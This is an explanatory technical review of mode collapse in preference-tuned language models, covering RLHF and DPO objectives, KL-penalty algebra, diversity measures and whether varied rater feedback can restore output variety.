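# Diverse feedback and diverse outputs as remedies for mode collapse and fragility in preference-tuned language models

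## Preference tuning, mode collapse and the two proposed remedies

A large language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes by repeatedly drawing a token from them. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents but poor at following requests, so then they tune it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference tuning, it learns from judgments of which of several responses is better.

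Preference tuning does much to make assistants useful, but since 2022 researchers have suspected that it also causes mode collapse, in which a model gives much the same answer each time someone asks it the same open question. One proposed remedy is to collect more varied feedback for training. The other is to train or prompt the model to give more varied answers. Some researchers hope that either remedy will also make models more robust.

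### From choices to a tuned model

Suppose the prompt is "Write a metaphor about time." The developer samples a candidate set of two responses from the model, one likening time to a river and the other to a glacier. A hundred raters read both, and 55 pick the river while 45 pick the glacier.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the developer next fits a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties choices to scores by a logistic curve:

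$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A 55% preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.20, which is suitably small for a near-even split. The scores are fitted only to predict choices. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that this is a different target from the quality of the model later trained against them.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts probability toward the responses that scored well. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the output distribution moves away from that of the reference model from which preference tuning started. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the reward dominate. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost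 in Post-Training?* that this kind of optimization can turn a slight majority among annotators into a strong preference for the majority view. In the example, weakening the penalty widens the river's lead in probability over the glacier, although 45 of 100 raters preferred the glacier.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but fits the language model directly to pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

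Both versions score each response separately. The standard objective doesn't measure variety across responses, so if twenty users ask for a metaphor and all of them get the river, the reward term doesn't penalize the repetition. Only the KL penalty can discourage it, and that penalty keeps the model close to the reference model, however varied or narrow the reference model's outputs are.

Finished assistants have usually been through several stages of post-training, so it is hard to tell which stage caused any loss of output diversity relative to the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the recipe for the Instruct version of Olmo 3, a model family with public checkpoints from every stage. The recipe is SFT on about 2.2 million examples, then DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on tasks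 with checkable answers and no KL penalty.

### Collapsed relative to what?

Mode collapse is easy to reproduce. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree and "hammer" 95% of the time when asked for a tool. When asked to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Among the 122 words they gave, "serendipity" ranks 113th by frequency in ordinary text, so the models were not just repeating common words.

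These shares pool responses from all the models, so they don't distinguish one model repeating itself from different models giving the same answer. Below, output diversity means how much independent responses to the same prompt differ. Mode collapse means that one model's outputs are concentrated on few answers relative to some baseline, so whether a model counts as collapsed depends heavily on the baseline chosen.

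Comparing a tuned model with its base model shows what tuning changed, but some of the base model's variety consists of mistakes, and losing those does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues therefore separated the loss of wrong outputs from narrowing among correct ones. Narrowing among correct outputs accounted for 38% of the lost variety on MBPP, a set of programming exercises, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

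A stricter baseline is the set of all good answers. Asked to name a tree, a model that met this baseline would spread its answers evenly across hundreds of familiar trees. This suits brainstorming, where the user wants to see the range of options. But people would struggle to meet this standard too, because they have favourite trees.

The third baseline is a human population. Parikh compared the models' answers with norms for what people say when asked to name members of a category, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports a similar gap for longer text. Over 23 models and 13 languages, the average similarity between one model's responses to a prompt was 0.857, compared with 0.657 between human responses. Basque was the only language in which the human responses were more alike. Because the comparison is between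 repeated samples from one model and responses from about three different people, it can show that replacing several writers with one model would make the available text less varied. It doesn't establish that a model repeats itself more than a single person would, since a person can't be resampled the way a model can.

Similarity scores can mislead without a suitable baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that had counted two responses as convergent when their similarity passed 0.8. The original baseline was responses to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11, so almost any responses on a shared topic look alike by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs also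 passed 0.8. A substantial part of the apparent convergence therefore came from answering the same prompt. Some convergence remained, since the original same-prompt pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs.

### Measuring variety

Five measures recur in this literature.

| Measure | What it computes | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | Number of different word sequences across the responses, adjusted for the number expected by chance | Higher means more varied wording |
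| Embedding distance | Average distance between responses after a separate model has turned each into a vector | 0 means the same content, 1 means dissimilar |
| Vendi Score | Effective number of dissimilar responses, from the entropy of the eigenvalues of their similarity matrix | 1 if all are identical, K if K responses are wholly unlike |
| Contradiction | How often a trained classifier finds that one response contradicts another, set against how often it finds agreement | Above 1 means contradictions predominate |
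| Collision probability | Chance that two independent responses to one prompt are the same | 1 means always the same answer |

Collision probability is simple enough to work by hand. If a model gives answer *a* with probability *p(a)*, two independent draws both land on *a* with probability *p(a)*², and summing over the answers gives

$$C = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

A model that gives one answer 80% of the time and a second answer the other 20% has C = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The inverse, 1/0.68, gives about 1.5 effective answers. A population that splits 40/30/20/10 over four answers has C = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, or about 3.3 effective answers.

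Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, divide the model's figure by the target population's. Here the ratio is 0.68/0.30, about 2.3. A ratio above 1 is mode collapse relative to that population, and a ratio below 1 is the opposite fault, over-dispersion. Over-dispersion does occur. On human solutions to programming problems, the four models they tested started out at ratios between 0.74 and 1.64. For long responses, which almost never match word for word, they average a similarity score between 0 and 1 instead of counting exact matches.

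A model can have a perfect ratio of 1 without matching the population's distribution, because the ratio compares only the amount of variety. For example, a model that split 10/20/30/40 over the same four answers, giving most weight to the one the population likes least, would also have C = 0.30 and a ratio of 1.

"Effective number" also has more than one definition. Schaeffer and colleagues derive theirs from Shannon entropy, which gives the 80/20 model 1.65 effective answers instead of 1.47. The choice of what to count can change the result far more. In their 750 model-written responses with metaphors about time, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the effective number of comparisons was 6.23. But 132 of the responses offered several metaphors, and among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86.

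The measures can also move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues compared the Think version of Olmo 3, which reasons at length before answering, with its base model on story prompts. The distinct n-gram score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the contradiction score stayed above 1. The tuned model's stories used more varied words but were closer in content, and they still contradicted one another in their details. The distinct n-gram score alone would have suggested that tuning increased diversity. Embedding distance can also be misleading. In a pilot, Parikh found that it made ernie-4.5 the clearest outlier among the models, but the distance came from wordiness and formatting. When answers were limited to one word, the model fell in the more conformist half.

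### How preference tuning came under suspicion

The term "mode collapse" was already used for generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that was prone to producing only a few kinds of picture. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, popularized it for language models in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). Janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model tended to reply that there is no one answer, and it often gave individual tokens a probability above 99%. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its answers fairly evenly, with a slight lean toward 42, while text-davinci-002 clearly favoured 97.

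Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities, did not help much. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the output became incoherent before it became usefully varied. Janus also edited answers partway through and let the model continue, but it often still ended with the same sentence.

Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, then learned from several sources that OpenAI hadn't used it on text-davinci-002 and added a prominent correction. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model to imitate samples selected for their high ratings. Before the correction, Janus had spent months discussing the behaviour as an effect of RLHF with dozens of people, and nobody had objected.

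Conjecture published a reply in March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. By then OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, which it did train with RLHF, and the model's outputs did not show the peak at 97. Conjecture found that the base model was not consistently more varied across four prompts for random numbers. It suggested that the KL penalty helps an RLHF model keep the variety of its reference model, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

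The evidence was thin, as the reply acknowledged. It rested on a handful of prompts, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 had just shown that an RLHF model's probabilities on test questions were more concentrated than warranted. A comment underneath raised an objection that seems to me more serious, about the use of next-token uncertainty as the measure.

A model can have many possible wordings at each step and still reach the same outcome every time. A commenter illustrated this with an anecdote in Janus's post from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI had accidentally over-trained a model against a reward for positive sentiment, and every story it began led to a wedding party. The commenter proposed measuring the embedding distance between completions instead. A member of the Conjecture team replied that they had tried this but gave up after finding large distances between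 similar completions.

After the exchange, the fixation on 97 no longer counted as evidence against RLHF, because it came from a model trained by imitation. One RLHF model did not show the fixation on a few prompts, but that is weak evidence about preference tuning in general.

### A prediction about varied criteria

Tan Zhi Xuan turned the worry into a testable prediction in another comment on Janus's post, which appears in the Alignment Forum's listing *All of xuan's Comments + Replies*. Xuan was a doctoral student at MIT, according to the forum profile, and is now an assistant professor of computer science at the National University of Singapore, according to Xuan's own page.

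Xuan suggested thinking of a language model as a mixture of speakers, which first samples a conversational goal and then samples words that suit it. On this view, because raters in RLHF score responses on a single scale of goodness, though people have many kinds of goodness in mind, training shifts the mixture toward the few goals that do well on that scale. If so, there should be less mode collapse when raters answer varied questions (is this interesting? helpful? accurate?) and perhaps when the training objective imitates the resulting distribution instead of maximizing one reward.

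Christiano replied that he agreed with the description of the base model but doubted that drawing goals at random was a good way to respect the variety of human goals. He thought it would be better to be able to choose the goal or to optimize an aggregate of several, and that a deterministic reward function would probably work for either. The mixture account also doesn't easily explain the number 97, since it is hard to name a conversational goal that 97 serves better than 58.

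The prediction combines a change to the data (varied criteria) with a change to the objective (imitating a distribution), and a good test would separate them. If a developer averages ratings on three criteria into one score, the model can again settle on whichever answer scores highest. Imitation preserves only the variety of what it imitates, as text-davinci-002 illustrates. Xuan was also responding to a post that still attributed that model's behaviour to RLHF, so the observations that prompted the prediction lend it little support.

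### Four kinds of varied feedback, and three kinds of robustness

Varied criteria are only one thing that "diverse feedback" can mean. In terms of the river and the glacier, a developer could do any of the following:

1. Vary the raters, by recruiting people from more countries, ages or professions to choose between the two metaphors.
2. Vary the criteria, by asking some raters which metaphor is clearer and others which is more surprising. The forum post *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* starts from a related point by the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that comparisons are always made with respect to some "covering consideration".
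3. Vary the candidates, so that raters see a glacier or a candle at all and not two rivers. One method is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.
4. Keep the disagreement, by recording the 55/45 split where a majority vote would record only that the river won.

A developer could recruit raters from forty countries and then discard their disagreements by keeping only the majority vote. Disagreement can also be added to the data without changing the raters. In one experiment, Dierking and colleagues flipped the preference label on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. This imitates the statistics of a divided population, but the minority labels don't represent the views of any identifiable group.

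A developer can make a model's outputs more diverse without collecting new feedback, by adding a reward for responses that differ from others, training on several good answers to each prompt, or asking a finished model for five metaphors instead of one. Conversely, a model trained on very varied feedback may still usually give the same answer to a prompt.

A narrow default is not always a fault. Dierking and colleagues distinguish default collapse, in which a model's answers to a neutral prompt concentrate on one perspective, from a loss of steerability, in which the model can no longer adopt another perspective when asked. An assistant that suggests a recipe with meat by default does little harm if it switches to vegan recipes when told that the user is vegan. Counting its answers to the neutral prompt would not show whether it can make that switch.

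Some also hope for greater robustness, which has three senses here. A model may withstand strong optimization against its reward model, which the one with the wedding parties did not. It may perform well on inputs unlike its training data. Or it may resist harmful requests, including disguised ones. Evidence for one kind of robustness is not evidence for the others. For example, a model that can write ten fresh metaphors for time might still give instructions for a weapon when the request is phrased as a story.

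## Theory: what the training objective does to variety

In the 2023 exchange over text-davinci-002, Conjecture suggested that the KL penalty helps an RLHF model keep the variety of its reference model. We can check part of this claim algebraically, because the RLHF objective has an exact optimal solution. If that solution already concentrates on one answer, a better optimizer will bring the model closer to collapse.

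### The best solution under a KL penalty

Fix a prompt, and let π(y) be the probability that the tuned model gives response y. Training tries to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here R(y) is the reward for response y, which in RLHF comes from the reward model, and π_ref(y) is that response's probability under the reference model. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the tuned model and the reference model, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how much the objective subtracts for each unit of divergence.

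Both sums average over the tuned model's own responses, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

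The term β log Z is the same for every model. The remaining term is at most zero, and it equals zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the unique optimum, and it gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives this proof and recommends thinking of such training as matching a target distribution. DPO has the same target.

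Whether the target is varied is the subject of GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Their main tool is the ratio of two responses' probabilities at the optimum. Z cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The relative probability of two responses therefore depends only on their reference probabilities, their rewards and β. The same formula holds for two groups of responses, such as all river metaphors and all glacier metaphors, if the reward is constant within each group.

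### Small reward gaps, large odds

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to compare time to a river or a glacier. The reference term is then zero, so the odds at the optimum are exp(reward gap/β). The raters' 55 to 45 split gives a reward gap of about 0.20.

| β | Odds in favour of the river | River's share | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 1.26 |
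| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 1.04 |
| 0.01 | about 500 million to 1 | over 99.99% | 1.00 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy reproduces the raters' split exactly, because the Bradley–Terry model uses the same exponential to relate rewards to choices. Smaller values of β exaggerate the split, and practitioners often use much smaller ones. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as common. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 gives odds of e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, to 1 in favor of the higher-reward response.

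Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Values of β from different papers are comparable only if the rewards have the same scale.

A weak KL penalty does little to prevent collapse because even a fully collapsed model loses little reward to it. Suppose the reference model has a thousand equally likely answers. A model that always gives one of them has a KL divergence of ln 1000, about 6.9, from the reference. At β = 0.001, the penalty is about 0.007, so a model that always gives an answer scoring 0.007 above the average does better on the objective than one that keeps all thousand answers equally likely.

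GX-Chen and colleagues simulated training with 100 possible outputs. With a small β, the trained distribution collapsed onto the output with the highest reward. A larger β gave better, though still imperfect, coverage of the good outputs, but also left more probability on the bad ones.

### Equal rewards keep the reference odds

When two responses earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between them. If the reference model makes the river response 15 times as likely as the other, so does the optimal policy, at every β. Lowering β makes bad answers less likely but doesn't make a rare good answer any more likely relative to an equally rewarded common one.

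Equal rewards are standard in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Dymetman shows that, as β approaches zero, the optimum in this setting approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up proportionally. For example, if the base model gives five responses probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%, and only the first three are correct, the optimum approaches 20%, 44%, 36%, 0% and 0%.

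This doesn't require a very small β. If the base model is right 10% of the time, the optimal policy is right 90% of the time at β = 0.23 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1.

GX-Chen and colleagues count equal rewards for correct answers among the causes of collapse. They are right if collapse is judged against the full set of good answers, because when the base model strongly favours one correct answer, the optimum does too. However, the optimum has as much variety among correct answers as the base model, so equal rewards can explain why tuning fails to add variety, but not why correct answers become less varied. The narrowing among correct answers that Karouzos and colleagues measured therefore needs another explanation, such as imitation during SFT, unequal rewards or training that missed the optimum.

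An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading out its probability, does change the odds. In GX-Chen and colleagues' general solution, a bonus with the same weight as the KL penalty reduces reference odds of 15 to 1 to √15, or about 3.9 to 1. But it also raises the probability of everything else that is unlikely under the reference model, including nonsense, and differences in reward still affect the odds exponentially.

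### Unequal rewards and a balance point for β

Often the better answer is also the rarer one. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of −4.05 (about 1.7%), while a rarer answer has a reward of 1.0 and a log reference probability of −5.95 (about 0.26%). The two are equally likely at the optimum when the reward term exactly offsets the reference term:

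$$\beta = \frac{1.0-0.75}{-4.05-(-5.95)} = \frac{0.25}{1.90} \approx 0.132$$

When β drops below this value, the better answer becomes more likely than the common one. In their simulation, the switch happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted.

The two answers have similar probabilities only near the balance point. At β = 0.15 the common answer is 1.3 times as likely as the better one, and at β = 0.10 the better answer is 1.8 times as likely as the common one. By β = 0.01 the better answer is about ten billion times as likely. The ratio stays within 3 to 1 in either direction only when β is between roughly 0.08 and 0.31. Other pairs of answers will usually have different balance points, so tuning β can't in general make all the good answers to a prompt equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore propose a method called MARA, which changes the rewards of good answers instead.

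Conjecture's suggestion is therefore right when β is large compared with the reward gaps, or among answers with equal rewards. In both cases, the penalty preserves the reference model's variety.

### Why forward KL is not a cure by itself

The penalty in the RLHF objective is the reverse KL divergence, an average over the tuned model's responses. The forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's responses instead:

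$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Forward KL grows without limit as the tuned model's probability approaches zero for any response the reference model can produce. Textbooks therefore call forward KL "mass covering" and reverse KL "mode seeking", and replacing reverse KL with forward KL looks like an obvious remedy. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) argues for this change in RLVR. It reports that forward KL and a related penalty, Jensen–Shannon divergence, improved accuracy both on a single attempt and over several attempts, where one correct answer is enough.

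The textbook labels, "mode-seeking" for reverse KL and "mass-covering" for forward KL, come from fitting a restricted model to a fixed target. For example, fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks puts the curve on one peak with reverse KL and spreads it across both with forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a model flexible enough to match the target finds both peaks with either divergence. In the RLHF objective, the penalty measures distance from the reference model, so changing the penalty also changes the target.

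To find the new target, consider moving a little probability to response y. This adds reward at the rate R(y) and reduces the penalty at the rate βπ_ref(y)/π(y). At the optimum the two rates must add up to the same number, Λ, for every response, or else shifting probability between responses would still raise the objective. Solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

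where Λ is greater than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards again leave the reference odds unchanged. With unequal rewards, probability now falls in inverse proportion to the distance below Λ, which is far gentler than an exponential. For two equally likely responses with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the odds are about 200 to 1 instead of e¹⁰⁰ to 1. Still, the better response gets 99.5% of the probability.

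The type of penalty strongly affects how rare the losing answers become, but has less effect on whether one answer dominates. The 2025 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* claimed that coverage depends mainly on factors other than the type of KL. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version lists the regularizer's type and strength, the reward and the reference model as jointly defining the target.

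A different proposal keeps the original target π\* and trains the model to minimize the forward KL divergence from π\* to the model, which is a mass-covering objective. This amounts to supervised fine-tuning on samples from π\*, which are hard to draw. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates this objective within small groups of responses to the same prompt. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) uses a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL, and notes that the forward end can leave some probability on poor responses. Covering the target helps only if the target is varied, as it may be when a checker gives all correct answers the same reward. If a reward gap has already put 99.99% of π\*'s probability on the river, a model that matches π\* perfectly will still write about the river almost every time.

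Experiments with forward penalties have had conflicting results. In contrast to *The Choice of Divergence*, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better when training a small Qwen model on mathematics, and suggested that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful there. If so, the forward penalty preserved variety that did not help with the task.

### "Every answer keeps a nonzero probability"

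Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) use the same closed-form optimum in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* to argue that KL penalties prevent mode collapse. They train one model to insert plausible errors into mathematical reasoning and another to catch them. Because the exponential in the optimum is always positive, the optimum gives every possible output some probability if the reference model does. They conclude that the first model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

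The premise is correct, and it rules out a probability of exactly zero. But an ordinary language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability with or without a penalty, so a model that in practice always answers "river" also meets this standard. At odds of e¹⁰⁰ to 1, a billion draws a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have produced the second answer. The collision probability would differ from 1 only in the 44th decimal place.

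Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates near the highest-scoring outputs as the penalty weight β goes to zero. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that concentration can also occur at a nonzero β. For any share below 100%, one solution strategy takes at least that share once the ratio of reward gap to β passes some finite value. The theorem covers both KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties.

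With the ordinary KL penalty, a response that has 1% of the probability under the reference model has at least 99% under the optimal policy once its reward exceeds the next-highest reward by 2 ln 99, or about 9.2, times β. At β = 0.001, a difference of about 0.0092 is enough.

Regularization may still be useful for other reasons. When Juneja and colleagues removed the entropy bonus from training, the accuracy of the solver guided by their error-catching model fell from 85.2% to 80.9%. They did not measure the variety of the generated errors in that test.

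### How real training departs from the optimum

A training run may stop long before it reaches the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on real user prompts with a learned reward model and two standard algorithms. In ten attempts at a prompt, the model gave an estimated 4.01 distinct kinds of answer before training and 3.96 or 3.88 after, depending on the algorithm. These changes were well within the margin of error, but average embedding distance fell from 0.22 to 0.19. Short training can evidently preserve much of a model's variety even when the objective's optimum is collapsed.

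Training can also collapse a model further than the optimum requires. In another experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally, so the optimum keeps the base model's odds. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. A run that gives only 1s has overshot the optimum unless the base odds were already extreme, and any run that settled on 2 has reversed the base model's preference, yet the paper presents the result as support for its theory.

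Dymetman shows one way this can happen, using a model small enough for exact calculation. The model generates three-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Each token is chosen using only the one before it, so the third can't depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.1, a single sequence had 97%, even though nine were correct and the target gave about half the probability to the six with a different middle token. The same model could have come much closer to the target, but spreading probability over more sequences would have produced more wrong answers, which a small β penalizes heavily.

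How far this applies to large language models depends on their flexibility. GX-Chen and colleagues treat them as flexible enough to match the target, so the direction of the divergence hardly matters. Dymetman thinks they generally can't match it, and cites proofs that some simple checks define targets no standard model can match. On that view, forward KL to the target has a real advantage. Even a model that can represent the target may collapse. One version of the toy model could represent it, but still collapsed at small β when training started from the base model. Starting from a solution for a moderate β largely avoided this.

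The closed form doesn't apply when there is no KL penalty, as in the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Instruct. With pass/fail rewards, every distribution over correct answers then scores the same, so the objective doesn't favor a varied one. Huang and colleagues argue that the updates themselves reduce variety. They prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and response length, three common RLVR algorithms soon put nearly all the probability on one strategy, meaning a group of solutions that the updates strengthen or weaken together. In their experiments, accuracy also eventually dropped abruptly, including in runs with a KL penalty.

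The algebra holds whether or not the reward model's scores track quality. In the Qwen3-1.7B experiment, one of the algorithms raised the average score from 10.94 to 15.56 on the reward model that guided training. On new prompts scored by a second reward model, the average rose from 1.17 to 1.28, a gain about the size of the standard error. A small β also magnifies scoring errors. At β = 0.001, an error of 0.01 in favour of one response multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The same exponential would amplify a slight preference among raters for familiar wording.

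## Theory: what varied feedback can change in the learned reward

The algebra above takes the rewards as given, but in RLHF they are learned from raters' choices. With β and the reference model fixed, more varied feedback can therefore make the optimal policy more varied only by changing the gaps between rewards.

### From a split vote to a reward gap

Developers fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. If a share p of raters prefers A to B, and the model is free to score this pair in any way, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the raters' odds:

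$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

As Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), comparisons determine only these gaps, because adding the same number to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Putting the gap into the closed-form optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

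So the optimum raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β, as Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. The table shows the effect for two responses that are equally likely under the reference model.

| Raters who prefer A | Reward gap | A's share at β = 1 | Odds for A at β = 0.1 | A's share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
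| 50% | 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 60% | ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 | 60% | 58 to 1 | 98.3% |
| 80% | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 80% | about 1 million to 1 | 99.9999% |
| 95% | ln 19 ≈ 2.94 | 95% | 19¹⁰, about 6 trillion to 1 | almost 100% |

Disagreement among raters makes the optimal policy less extreme. If a developer recruits a wider range of raters and the split moves from 95/5 to 60/40, the odds in favor of A at β = 0.1 fall from 6 trillion to 1 to 58 to 1. But someone using the model would hardly notice, since the effective number of answers rises only from 1.00 to 1.03. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. A's share stays below 75% only if the raters are split more evenly than 52.7 to 47.3 at β = 0.1, or 50.3 to 49.7 at β = 0.01.

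Even a perfect tie between responses A and B only preserves the reference model's odds between them. Adding new raters may also reverse the majority without shrinking it. For example, if the split moves from 60/40 in favor of A to 40/60, the model collapses onto B as strongly as it would have collapsed onto A.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. In their simplest example, 51% of raters prefer one of two responses and there is no KL penalty. The best policy then always gives that response, because any probability on the other lowers the average reward.

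A KL penalty avoids this outcome but introduces the reference model's biases. Even at β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the raters' odds by the reference odds. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, but the reference model's odds are 99 to 1 for B. The optimal policy then gives A a probability of about 1.5%, so it rarely produces the answer most raters prefer, even if the reward model predicts their preferences perfectly.

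Xiao and colleagues therefore looked for a regularizer that reproduces the raters' proportions. Their target, a preference-matching policy, gives each response a probability proportional to exp(reward). The same rearrangement that solved the RLHF objective shows how to reach it:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\bigl[R(y) - \ln \pi(y)\bigr] = \ln Z - \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi\,\Big\|\,\frac{e^{R}}{Z}\right)$$

The right side is largest when π equals the target, exp(R)/Z. The average of the added term, −ln π(y), over the policy's outputs is the policy's entropy. Xiao and colleagues prove that the only other regularizers that work differ from this one by terms that don't affect the optimum. The resulting objective is equivalent to standard RLHF with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every possible text the same probability.

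Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but split the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights. One part rewards entropy, and the other (cross-entropy) penalizes responses that are unlikely under the reference model. An entropy weight of 1 leaves the raters' odds unamplified. If the cross-entropy weight is also set to 0.1, the reference odds of 99 to 1 shrink to 99^0.1, or about 1.6 to 1, and A's share in the example rises from 1.5% to about 49%.

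Models lose diversity because developers give the entropy part of the KL penalty a weight far below 1, and because the penalty ties that part to the reference model's preferences. Both papers attribute the loss to the KL penalty itself, which is slightly misleading. Removing the penalty makes the loss worse, as the 51/49 example shows.

Dropping the reference model altogether creates a different problem, because meaningless responses can be so numerous that together they outweigh the sensible ones. Suppose one sensible response scores 20 points higher than each of a trillion meaningless ones. A preference-matching policy makes the sensible response about 485 million times as likely as any single meaningless one, but the meaningless ones together are still about 2,000 times as likely as the sensible one. Even very short responses can exceed a trillion possibilities. OPT-1.3B, one of the two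 models in the experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which gives more than 100 trillion strings of three tokens.

The number of wordings also affects how often a preference-matching model gives each sensible answer. If there are ten times as many ways to write the river metaphor as the glacier metaphor, and all of them score the same, the model writes about rivers ten times as often, even though the raters have no preference between the two.

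Xiao and colleagues ran into the first problem in practice. With the plain regularizer, OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable each token is) of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. They switched to a conditional version, which applies the entropy term only where the reference probability is above a threshold and uses a KL term elsewhere.

They trained OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B this way on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For each test prompt, they sampled two responses and compared the trained model's relative probabilities for the pair with the reward model's predicted preference. The average divergence between the two fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 for Llama, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT.

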